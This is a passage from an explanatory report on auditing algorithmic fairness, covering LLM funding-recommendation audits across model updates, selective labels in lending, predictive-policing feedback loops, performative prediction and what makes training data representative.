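| British university (compared with US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

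*Compared with White American names.

Taken together, the changes over the first year were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But the thousands of responses involved only 36 founder names, and no single change was significant once Facchini adjusted for this and for the number of comparisons. The effect for female founders changed as much in the last five weeks as it had in the previous year. Because the prompt stayed the same, OpenAI probably changed something, but the responses cannot show whether it altered its software or replaced the model. The 2025 responses also lack a record of which model produced them.

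The preference for elite universities persisted in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across every provider and both generations of models. An investor could therefore still learn from an old audit what to look for, but not how large the effect would be or where it would appear. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. But among the founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the new model fairer.

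This evidence has limits. Elite education is not a legally protected characteristic, and a preference for it may have a business justification. Facchini chose it as the main effect because it was large enough to track. Nobody checked what gender or origin people would infer from the names. For three of the four providers, the old and new models were tested a year apart, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a new model from anything else that changed. After seeing the first two rounds of data, Facchini developed the theory that audits expire, so those rounds are not an independent test of it.

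The providers' documents are stronger evidence that an audit can become outdated without the customer doing anything. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. OpenAI said it would give six months' notice before retiring such a model but gave three for GPT-4.1, and Mistral also gave three months instead of six. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in its online changelog. An employer in New York could have relied on an audit for up to a year, even if the audited model became unavailable during that time.

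### What people do with the scores

A model can give equal recommendations to two groups and still be part of an unequal process. The original lending model rejects 100 good risks in each group. Suppose loan officers review the rejections and approve 60 of those from group A but only 20 from group B. The approval rate for good risks then rises from 80% in both groups to 92% in group A and 84% in group B.

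Officials use scores selectively. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. The judges had a reason, since courts have long treated youth as grounds for a lighter sentence. A test of the scores alone would therefore have overstated how harshly the system treated young people.

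People can also adopt a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with help from simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The candidates were not applying for real jobs, so participants may have had less reason to question the advice than an employer would.

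Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that candidate lists compiled by recruiters on a recruitment platform were fairer by gender than those produced by AI alone. More deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer results. Human review may therefore help when reviewers have time to form their own judgement, but an organisation cannot assume that it will correct a biased model.

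### Testing the system that runs

Karvonen and Marks argue for more realistic tests. A company that sells a model to thousands of employers cannot test every use, since four versions of an instruction, three employers, two answer formats and two levels of selectivity already make 48 combinations. An individual employer has an easier task because it knows its own prompt, documents, threshold and level of compression. It can test that combination on pairs of applications that differ only in race or gender, and needs to repeat the test whenever it changes any part of the combination.

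Facchini proposes that every response include the version of the model that produced it, and that organisations keep this record with the exact prompt. Such records would have shown whether GPT-4.1 was the same model in both years. But they would not reveal every change. The preference of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the responses carried the same model name both times. Facchini had repeated each model's test only once, so could not tell whether Anthropic had changed something or the results normally vary that much.

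Facchini also wants a new audit whenever a provider announces a change, instead of one at a fixed interval. If the model changes in the second month, this is better than waiting for an annual audit, but it cannot catch unannounced changes. Organisations therefore also need regular checks that are large enough to be useful. With 5,400 requests per run, Facchini's test could reliably detect a change of 0.10 in the effect of education, but a change in the effect of origin would have to be about 0.17, even before allowing for the small number of names. Running the test several times at the start would show how much the results vary when nothing has changed, and so reduce false alarms. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid unannounced updates, because it decides when to replace the model.

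None of these checks covers what staff do with the results. To check that, an employer would have to record the model's recommendation and the recruiter's decision for each candidate. It could then calculate the gap between groups at each stage and find out whether the model or the recruiters had caused it.

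## How decisions alter the data used to check them

An organisation's decisions can change the records it later uses to look for bias, even if the applicants, the model and the staff stay the same. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Police find more drug offences where they patrol more, and a hospital that acts on a model's warning may prevent the illness the model predicted.

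### Outcomes that nobody sees

A label is selective if it is available only after a particular decision. Suppose again that seasonal workers have joined group B, so the hypothetical lender approves only half of the group's good risks.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 400 | 250 |
| Approved and defaulted | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 100 | 250 |
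| Rejected, would have defaulted | 400 | 400 |

The model rejects half of group B's good risks and only a fifth of group A's, but the lender's repayment records cover only the people it approved. In those records, 80% of group A's borrowers and 71% of group B's repaid, so a manager might conclude that the model is too generous to group B.

True positive rates calculated from these records would not reveal the problem, because the lender approved everyone in them and the rate is therefore 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap between the groups is always zero when calculated this way. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), testing only on people with known outcomes (the "known good-bad" approach) can be highly misleading about fairness.

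If the model overrates a type of applicant, the lender approves those people, sees them default and can correct the model. But if it underrates seasonal workers and the lender rejects them all, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. More years of records would not help, because they would also lack repayment data for seasonal workers.

In a simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a borrower's credit score rose by one point after a repayment and fell by one after a default. Four existing training methods left gaps in true positive rates of 30 to 41 percentage points. Three of the four were designed to limit unfairness, but they measured it among approved applicants, where the gap was always zero. A new method, which predicts the missing outcomes and encourages the lender to approve some uncertain applicants, reduced the gap to 3 percentage points. However, the lender's funds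 grew from 1,000 to only about 1,250, compared with about 1,630 under the other methods.

Predicted outcomes also introduce errors. The error in a group's estimated base rate equals its rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error for the people rejected. The lender rejects 65% of group B, so if its predictions for them average 20 points too low, it will estimate the group's base rate at 37% instead of 50%.

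Rejected people may also stop applying. If 300 of the 650 people the lender rejects in group B gave up, it would approve 350 of the remaining 700, or 50%, the same as in group A. The gap in selection rates would disappear even though the lender made no additional loans. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises the related question of whether to test a hiring model on a company's own applicants or on everyone who applies for similar jobs.

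### A feedback loop in policing

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread across the city and roughly equal between racial groups, but the police records were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas. Although the algorithm used no information about race, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into it. As a result, it predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

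*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple mathematical model. One officer covers two areas and visits one each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of all recorded incidents. The officer finds crime at each area's true rate, and only patrols add new records.

In the Oakland data, the area with the most incidents (area 1) starts with 609 on file and the next (area 2) with 379. Estimated drug offences are 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so area 1 should get 56.7% of patrols if patrols are meant to match crime. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the police update the split once a year and the number of incidents found always equals its average. In the first year, the officer spends 225 days in area 1 and finds 830 incidents, and 140 days in area 2 and finds 395.

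| Start of year | Incidents on file, area 1 | Incidents on file, area 2 | Patrols sent to area 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 609 | 379 | 61.6% |
| 2 | 1,439 | 774 | 65.0% |
| 3 | 2,315 | 1,134 | 67.1% |
| 4 | 3,219 | 1,472 | 68.6% |
| 5 | 4,143 | 1,795 | 69.8% |
| 6 | 5,083 | 2,106 | 70.7% |

The new records seem to justify the policy at every step. In the first year, Area 1 gets 62% of patrols and accounts for 68% of the newly recorded incidents, so an auditor relying on those counts might even call it under-policed.

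Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually spends all their time in the area with more crime, even if the rates are as close as 11% and 10%. If the rates are equal, the split of the officer's time settles at a random value that depends on the starting counts, and the police never learn that the areas are alike. Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as patrol records, the model's long-run share for area 1 is about 60%, still above the correct 57%.

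They correct this by discarding records in proportion to patrols. In the first year the police would discard 61.6% of the incidents they found in area 1 and 38.4% of those in area 2. That leaves about 318 incidents from area 1 and 243 from area 2, so area 1 accounts for 56.7% of the remaining records, which is the correct share. Area 1's share of patrols then falls to 59.8% in the second year and 59.0% in the third. Counting incidents per day of patrol would remove the same distortion without discarding records.

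The correction cannot fix bias in how officers record crime. If two areas had equal crime but officers recorded half the offences in one and a quarter in the other, the corrected method would send two-thirds of patrols to the first. The model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. Matching patrols to crime is also only one possible goal.

Critics have questioned how far the Oakland study applies to real policing. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, noted that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Others objected that PredPol's software learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study's data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports. The 20% increase is a bigger weakness because it was an assumption. The simulation therefore shows how a loop could develop but not how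 strong it would be in practice.

### When help changes the outcome

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that this can make a model fail a fairness measure it met in training, even when the people and the model stay the same.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to flag patients likely to be readmitted. Without help, 200 of every 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, would be readmitted. The model flags 160 of them, along with 160 patients who would not be. Nurses telephone every flagged patient. The calls prevent half of the readmissions among flagged patients in group A but none in group B, perhaps because the nurses don't speak those patients' language.

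| Per 1,000 patients | Either group, without help | Group A, after calls | Group B, after calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged but readmitted | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| Flagged patients who were readmitted | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The model now looks worse for group A, the group that benefited, by all three outcome-based measures. The unfairness is in the telephone calls, which helped group A but not group B and so produced the gap. An auditor who saw only the error rates would probably try to fix the wrong thing. Retraining could also do harm, because the new data would make flagged patients in group A look low-risk, and the hospital might stop calling them.

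Demographic parity still holds because it doesn't depend on outcomes, and the model still flags 320 people in each group. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measuring errors against what would have happened without the intervention. By that standard, the true positive rate is still 80% in both groups. But nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who got help. To estimate this, the hospital would have to withhold calls from some patients at random, or assume that it had recorded everything that affected both who got help and who returned.

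A gap of this kind can be harmful. In Mishler and Dalmasso's example, a model predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners, and lenders respond by approving more low-income applicants from one group. If approvals for them rise from 30% to 90%, their chance of owning a home rises from 45% to 76%, while equally poor applicants in the other group stay at 45%. The policy helped the first group, but applicants in the other could reasonably ask why they did not get the same chance.

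### The delayed effects of fairness rules

A rule meant to protect a group can also change that group's later prospects. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this with a model in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank profits on average only when that chance is above 80%. Borrowers whose chance of repayment is between two-thirds and 80% would benefit from loans that the bank does not want to make.

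Suppose a group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance, 20 have a 60% chance, and the other 40 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the members most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.3 |
| 60% | +11.3 |
| 80% | −0.8 |
| 100% | −12.8 |

A bank interested only in profit would lend to 20% of a group. A rule requiring equal selection rates would help the group if it raised that share to 40%, but would lower the group's average score if it forced the bank to match another group's rate of 80%.

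Liu and colleagues simulated lending with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal true positive rates did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule lowered the average. They also proved that either rule can help or harm, depending on the groups' scores.

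These results are a reason for caution about one rule under certain conditions, but only weak evidence against fairness rules in general. The model covers a single round of lending, assumes that rejection does not harm borrowers, and counts only credit scores, although a loan may also pay for a degree. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, a fairness rule is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score directly while limiting lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a chosen limit.

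### Models that learn from other models

A model's output can become another model's training data. If the lender trained a new model to predict whom the old one had approved, the new model would learn to reject seasonal workers too. One model's output can also enter another's data by accident. Lum and Isaac recall Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches and overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. Many people attribute the error to Google's recommendation system, which had begun to suggest flu searches to people without flu.

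Text written by language models could create a similar loop. Suppose a dialect makes up 10% of the original text, and each model produces it only 80% as often as it appeared in training. If every model learns only from the previous one's output, the dialect's share falls to 3.3% after five generations. If half of each later training set is original text, the share levels off at about 6.7%. The 80% figure is invented, and a real model might underproduce the dialect by less or even exaggerate it.

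### Checking a model when outcomes arrive late

Defaults often appear sooner than full repayments, so loans of different ages are not comparable. Suppose 10% of each group's loans default in each of the first two years. If group A's loans are two years old and group B's are one year old, the lender will see default rates of 20% in group A and 10% in group B, although the risk is the same. The lender should compare loans of the same age.

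Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm, just as comparing many groups does. With 40 independent quarterly checks at the usual 5% limit, the chance of at least one false alarm would reach 87%. A sequential test avoids this by setting a single limit on that chance for the whole period.

Suppose 80% of group B's borrowers normally repay, and the lender wants to know quickly if that falls to 70%. The lender starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, after each repayment and by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, after each default, and investigates if it reaches 20. If the repayment rate is still 80%, the chance of the value ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the lender checks. If the rate has fallen to 70%, the value takes a little over 100 completed loans on average to reach 20.

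This test still covers only approved borrowers. To learn about the others, the lender could approve a random tenth of the people it would normally reject. In group B that means 65 extra loans, of which about 25 would be repaid. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 250 rejected applicants who would have repaid, with a margin of error of roughly 75. The true positive rate for group B would then be between about 43% and 59%. The same method would give a range of about 72% to 90% for group A, so the gap would be clear.

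About 40 of those 65 borrowers would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender. Smaller loans would limit the damage. The lender could also leave out the riskiest applicants, but it would then learn nothing about them. Valdrighi and colleagues tried a version of their method that always rejected applicants with less than a 25% chance of approval, and the gap in the lending simulation was still only 5 points. Random checks serve the same purpose in welfare investigations, as in Amsterdam's later pilot. They cause no defaults, but they burden people whom nobody suspects.

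### When nobody records group membership

Many organisations do not know who belongs to which group, as with the pymetrics applicants whose race was missing. An auditor may then infer membership from surnames or addresses, but mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. If 95% of the people the auditor assigns to group A belong there, and 70% of those assigned to group B do, the measured approval rates will be about 49% and 40%. The ratio will then be 0.80, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

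That calculation assumes the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. If the auditor identifies group B by a district where the lender approves few people, the gap will look too large instead. For example, if half of group B lives in that district and has an approval rate of 20%, while the other half has a rate of 50%, the auditor would report 20% when the group's true rate is 35%.

Auditors can also look for unequal treatment without defining the groups first. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested this approach on a scoring rule that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used from 2012 to 2023. DUO used the rule to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Students received higher scores if they were younger, in vocational education or living near their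 parents. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

The tool begins with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which "high risk" ratings vary most and splits it into two sets of similar students, stopping when another split would make the clusters too small. The researchers set aside 20% of the records to test whether the differences between clusters were real. For 2014, the tool produced three clusters.

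| Students in cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The migration figures came from the national statistics office, not the tool. The office supplied totals for each combination of education, age and distance, which the researchers used to estimate each cluster's make-up. If migration background made no difference to ratings within a cluster, the table would imply that the rule rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of the others.

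The tool was bound to find some difference, because it grouped students by the same three features that determined their scores. It provides a short list of places to look, but without the official totals an auditor would have had to guess which protected group was affected, and those totals could have revealed the disparity without any clustering. The audit also could not properly compare error rates, because the true outcome was known only for the 3,179 students whose cases DUO had reviewed by hand.

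### How rarely anyone checks

Few deployed systems get even this much scrutiny. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. An audit rate can't be calculated from these two numbers, because nobody knows how many of the 234 are still in use and some audits remain secret. The review is also a working draft from Eticas, an organisation that carries out audits, includes its own in the count and argues for more auditing. Even so, the shortage is hard to dispute, as the review found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

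Wealthier places have gaps too. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York City's hiring law published an audit.

One of Eticas's unpublished audits examined a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children to find those whose rights were at risk. The developers chose to predict whether the authorities would separate a child from their family, because the model predicted that outcome best. Children whose suffering had never reached the child protection agency therefore counted as safe. The model was also almost nine times as likely to give a high-risk prediction to children with a relative who had passed through the agency. This may partly reflect real danger, but it also means that one contact with the agency makes further contact with the family more likely.

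The developers reported that the model scored 0.94 out of 1 at ranking children by risk. At the threshold in use, it missed 27% of the children whom the authorities later separated. The authorities separated about 3 children in 1,000 and the system flagged the top 5%, so roughly 1 in 23 flagged children would have been separated. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training and test data had included none.

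Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding and to agree on publication before anyone knows the findings. Auditors would gain business from this, but such a contract would have prevented the government and its funder from keeping the child-welfare report secret. It would not guarantee access to systems outside the funder's control. Amnesty International abandoned an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it could not get access, and published its methods and human rights findings instead.

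## What makes a dataset representative

The child-welfare model in Latin America scored 16- and 17-year-olds although its training data contained nobody of that age. The usual remedy for such gaps is to ask for "representative" data, but the word has several meanings, and a dataset may be representative in one sense but not in another.

### Meanings of the word

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the term "representative" in 1979 and 1980 and found six uses. Some writers meant it as praise and offered no evidence. Others meant that nothing had influenced who was selected, that the sample was a miniature of the population, that its members were typical, or that it covered the population's variety. Scientists also used it loosely and then made it precise by describing how they had sampled.

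*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) shows that these uses of "representative" persist. It examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. The idea of coverage appeared in 61% of them and the idea of a miniature of the population in 14%, while 9% claimed their data was representative without justifying it.

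Calling something typical can also leave people out. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Its researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, but they also wanted a homogeneous population and left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. Chasalow and Levy conclude that writers who call data "representative" usually need to say whom the data represent and in what respect.

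Three of the meanings of "representative" matter most for fairness because they call for different datasets. A dataset can mirror a population, so that each group's share of the records equals its share of the people. It can cover every group, with enough records of each, however small the group. Or it can resemble the people the model will score.

### A group that is 1% of the population

Suppose group B makes up 1% of a lender's applicants, and half of each group would repay, as before. The lender uses the history model, which approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B, including half of the group B applicants who would repay. The lender can afford a test set of 10,000 records and plans to expand into a region where group B makes up 20% of applicants.

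| Test set of 10,000 | Records from group B | Margin of error for B's true positive rate | Approval rate in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors current applicants | 100 | ±14 points | 49.9% |
| Matches the new region | 2,000 | ±3 points | 47.0% |
| Equal numbers | 5,000 | ±2 points | 42.5% |

The first dataset gives the right approval rate for current applicants, which the lender needs for its budget, but the lender can learn very little about group B from it. The last measures group B well, but its overall approval rate is wrong for both places. The middle one is right for the new region only if group B's members there resemble those the lender already knows. Getting the proportions right does not guarantee this, so the lender would do better to collect records from the region.

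Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard ran a similar comparison on census records from California, where Native Americans were 0.9% of the people. To predict income, they trained models on samples of 31,306 people. One sample matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, so it contained about 280 Native Americans. Another over-represented people with unusual records, to cover more of the population's variety.

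The mirrored sample produced almost the same average error as training data five times its size. The coverage sample's error was 5% higher, but it reduced the gap in predicted incomes involving Native Americans from 0.24 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. A measure based on equalised odds also improved. Both measures compare distributions of predictions, so predictions for Native Americans may not have become more accurate.

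Outside California, the coverage model beat the mirrored model in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4% across all 50. A lender that expects its applicants to change might therefore accept a model that is slightly less accurate on its current applicants.

More racial variety in the sample did not always mean a smaller gap. A third sample, drawn with a different method for increasing variety, was the most racially diverse but reduced the gap only to 0.21. Methods for finding unusual records help a small group only if its members' records are unusual.

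### Why size does not replace sampling

A dataset of millions can be less informative than a few hundred randomly chosen people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, explained why with an identity for the error in an average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the number of records and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between having the outcome and being in the sample. The identity is exact and holds for any sample. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N, but ρ can be larger when people select themselves.

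Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, report whether they will vote for Donald Trump, and ρ is −0.005. If opinion is evenly split, σ is 0.5, and the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample has a standard error of 0.5 / √n, which equals 2.5 points when n is about 400. The estimate from 2.3 million answers is therefore about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people.

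Very small differences in behaviour can produce such a correlation. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) points out that Trump voters need only be 0.001 less likely than other voters to answer. If 0.95% of Trump voters respond and 1.05% of other voters do, Trump's share of the responses is 0.95 / 2.00, or 47.5%, instead of 50%. The error would remain even if the respondents matched the electorate by age, sex and race.

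The usual margin of error for a sample of 2.3 million people would be about 0.06 percentage points, which makes the wrong answer look extremely precise. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

The number of random records that a dataset is worth is roughly

(n / (N − n)) / ρ²

The size of the equivalent random sample depends on the fraction of the population in the dataset, not on the number of records. With the same ρ, 10,000 people from a city of a million would also be worth about 400 randomly sampled people, while half of any large population would be worth 40,000. A seminar notice from Stockholm University expresses the same result as a design effect, which is how many times more records the dataset needs than a random sample of equal accuracy. The design effect grows in proportion to the population, and in the election example it is about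 5,750.

The problem also affects fairness tests. Suppose a model is right about 83% of group A and 80% of group B, and the developer tests it on volunteers. In group B, 11% of the people it is right about volunteer, compared with 9% of the people it is wrong about. Its accuracy among group B's volunteers is then 83%. If group A's volunteers are typical of their group, the test misses the three-point gap. Doubling both of group B's volunteering rates would not change the result.

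*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that two surveys conducted in India between May and September 2021 overestimated how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with official records. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and the smaller 2,700, but the smaller was more carefully designed and more accurate. In Meng's identity, the term for data quantity was about 2.6 times worse for the smaller survey (588 against 224), so its correlation must have been less than about two-fifths of the larger survey's. This assumes the official records are correct.

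Random selection does not guarantee a representative dataset if the list it draws from is incomplete. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) notes that no sample size can overcome bias in this list, called the sampling frame. A lender that samples at random from its approved borrowers will never draw a rejected applicant, however many records it takes.

*No Free Delivery Service* (2024) extends this concern to machine learning and likewise finds that adding data is a very inefficient way to fix poor sampling. But an unrepresentative sample does less harm to some predictions than to averages. Suppose the lender's records contain too few people without a steady income, but those they do contain repay as often as those they leave out. The records will overstate the average repayment rate, but a model can still learn the correct rate for each group. The model goes wrong if people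 in the records repay more or less often than people outside them with the same features. Chasalow and Levy describe a related dispute among epidemiologists over whether studies of causes need representative samples, or whether only opinion polls and public health statistics do.

### How much each group's data helps

Once the records are sound, a developer needs to know how many to collect from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error in a group:

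error ≈ a / (group's records)^p + b / (all records)^q + c

The first term shrinks as the developer adds records from the group. The second shrinks with records from anyone, because some of what a model learns applies to everybody. The last term, c, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. The other letters are also constants, which the researchers estimated by training models on datasets of different sizes and proportions.

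The estimates varied widely between tasks. The table shows how much the first term would shrink if the number of records from the group doubled, and whether the total number of records also mattered in the fitted formula.

| Task | Group | Fall in the first term | Did the total matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pictured animal or vehicle travel by air or land? | Animals | 28% | No |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients aged 55 or over | 13% | No |
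| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients under 55 | 9% | Yes |
| What rating did a reviewer give a book? | History books | 5% | Yes |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Women | 1% | Yes |

Learning about vehicles did little to help a model recognise animals, but most of what predicted men's incomes apparently also predicted women's. Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on the exact values of the fitted constants, because quite different values can fit the same results.

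The formula also suggests how to divide a fixed budget. If p is the same for every group, the average error across the population is lowest when each group's share of the records is proportional to

(population share × a)^(1 / (p + 1))

Suppose p is 0.5, a is 1 and c is 10% in both groups, and the lender has 10,000 training records. The second term doesn't depend on how the lender divides the records, so the table omits it.

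| Records from group B | B's error | A's error | Average error if B is 1% | Average error if B is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 11.0% | 11.10% | 12.8% |
| 446 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 11.06% | 11.8% |
| 2,000 | 12.2% | 11.1% | 11.13% | 11.3% |
| 5,000 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.41% | 11.4% |

Even the average error is lowest when group B's share of the dataset is larger than its share of the population. The 101st record from group B reduces its error much more than the 9,901st from group A reduces group A's, which more than makes up for group B's small size. Taking 446 records from group B instead of 100 cuts its error by over five points and slightly lowers the average. If group B were harder to learn about, with an a of 4 instead of 1, the best number for the average would be about 1,050. Taking equal numbers from both groups minimises the higher of the two error rates, and raises group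 A's error by only 0.4 points compared with mirroring the population.

Experiments on five datasets broadly supported this. Average error changed little over a wide range of proportions, while the error in each group could change considerably. A developer can therefore often reduce the error for a small group without increasing it much for everyone else.

But the formula assumes that more data never makes a model worse, and Rolf and colleagues found a case where it did. They trained a model on 16,965 skin images from several studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of these, and all of SONIC's images were benign. When they left SONIC out, the model became better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in images from the other studies. Its score rose from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. The SONIC images had probably misled the model about how common cancer was in the other studies.

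### When balancing helped and when it did nothing

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested balance more directly. They took models already trained on a general dataset and trained them further on sets of equal size, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The data included chest X-rays, skin images and online comments.

The effect of a group's share of the training data depended on how the data was grouped. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. But a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it was trained on none from that source. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share. Groups that were rare in the original data, had poor results or had an uneven mix of outcomes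 often gained nothing.

Alloula and colleagues propose that balancing the groups in a dataset matters when the model represents those groups differently. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before making its prediction. If the numbers for sick men and sick women are similar, and so are those for healthy men and healthy women, what the model learns from men also works for women. If they differ, the model needs examples of both men and women.

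In one experiment, models had to sort handwritten digits, some red and some green, into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and a model trained only on red digits did about as well on green ones. A model trained only on digits below five did much worse on the higher digits, because it had not learned which of those shapes were odd.

They also proved a limit on how much balance can affect a group's accuracy. Let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of representations, among people with the same outcome. If a developer changes the groups' shares and retrains only the final layer, a group's accuracy can change by at most 2ε more than overall accuracy does. With an ε of 0.03 and an overall change of 1 point, the limit is 7 points. For ordinary accuracy, the limit also requires the groups to have equal base rates, a condition the theorem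 as stated omits. For example, suppose retraining raises the true and false positive rates by 20 points each. Overall accuracy stays the same if half of all people are positive, but it rises by 16 points in a group where 90% are.

In the experiments, the difference between representations correlated with how much balance mattered, including when the researchers retrained whole models. In two large models for reading X-rays, balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by procedure type or X-ray angle improved accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. A developer could use the difference between representations to decide which kinds of balance to pay for. But this measure needs enough people from each group to be reliable, and comparing white with non-white patients could miss a difference affecting one ethnic group. Alloula and colleagues warn that organisations could misuse the findings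 to avoid investing in data about marginalised groups.

Balancing has worked better in other studies. Alloula and colleagues cite several in which rebalancing made models fairer, including work by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2024) on models that connect images with text. But Alloula and colleagues also cite studies of medical images in which a larger share of women in the data did not improve results for women and sometimes made them worse.

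Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, found a similar mixture in face detection, the task of locating faces in a photograph. They labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex, then trained models on equal-sized sets that each left out one ethnic group. The table gives the share of faces each model found.

| Left out of training | Asian faces | Black faces | Indian faces | White faces |
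|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not make the model worse at finding them. Leaving out Black faces lowered performance by 2 to 3 points, but the model was still worst at finding Black faces when they were included. The theory about representations might explain the difference, but Moussi and colleagues did not test it. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and one person assigned all the labels.

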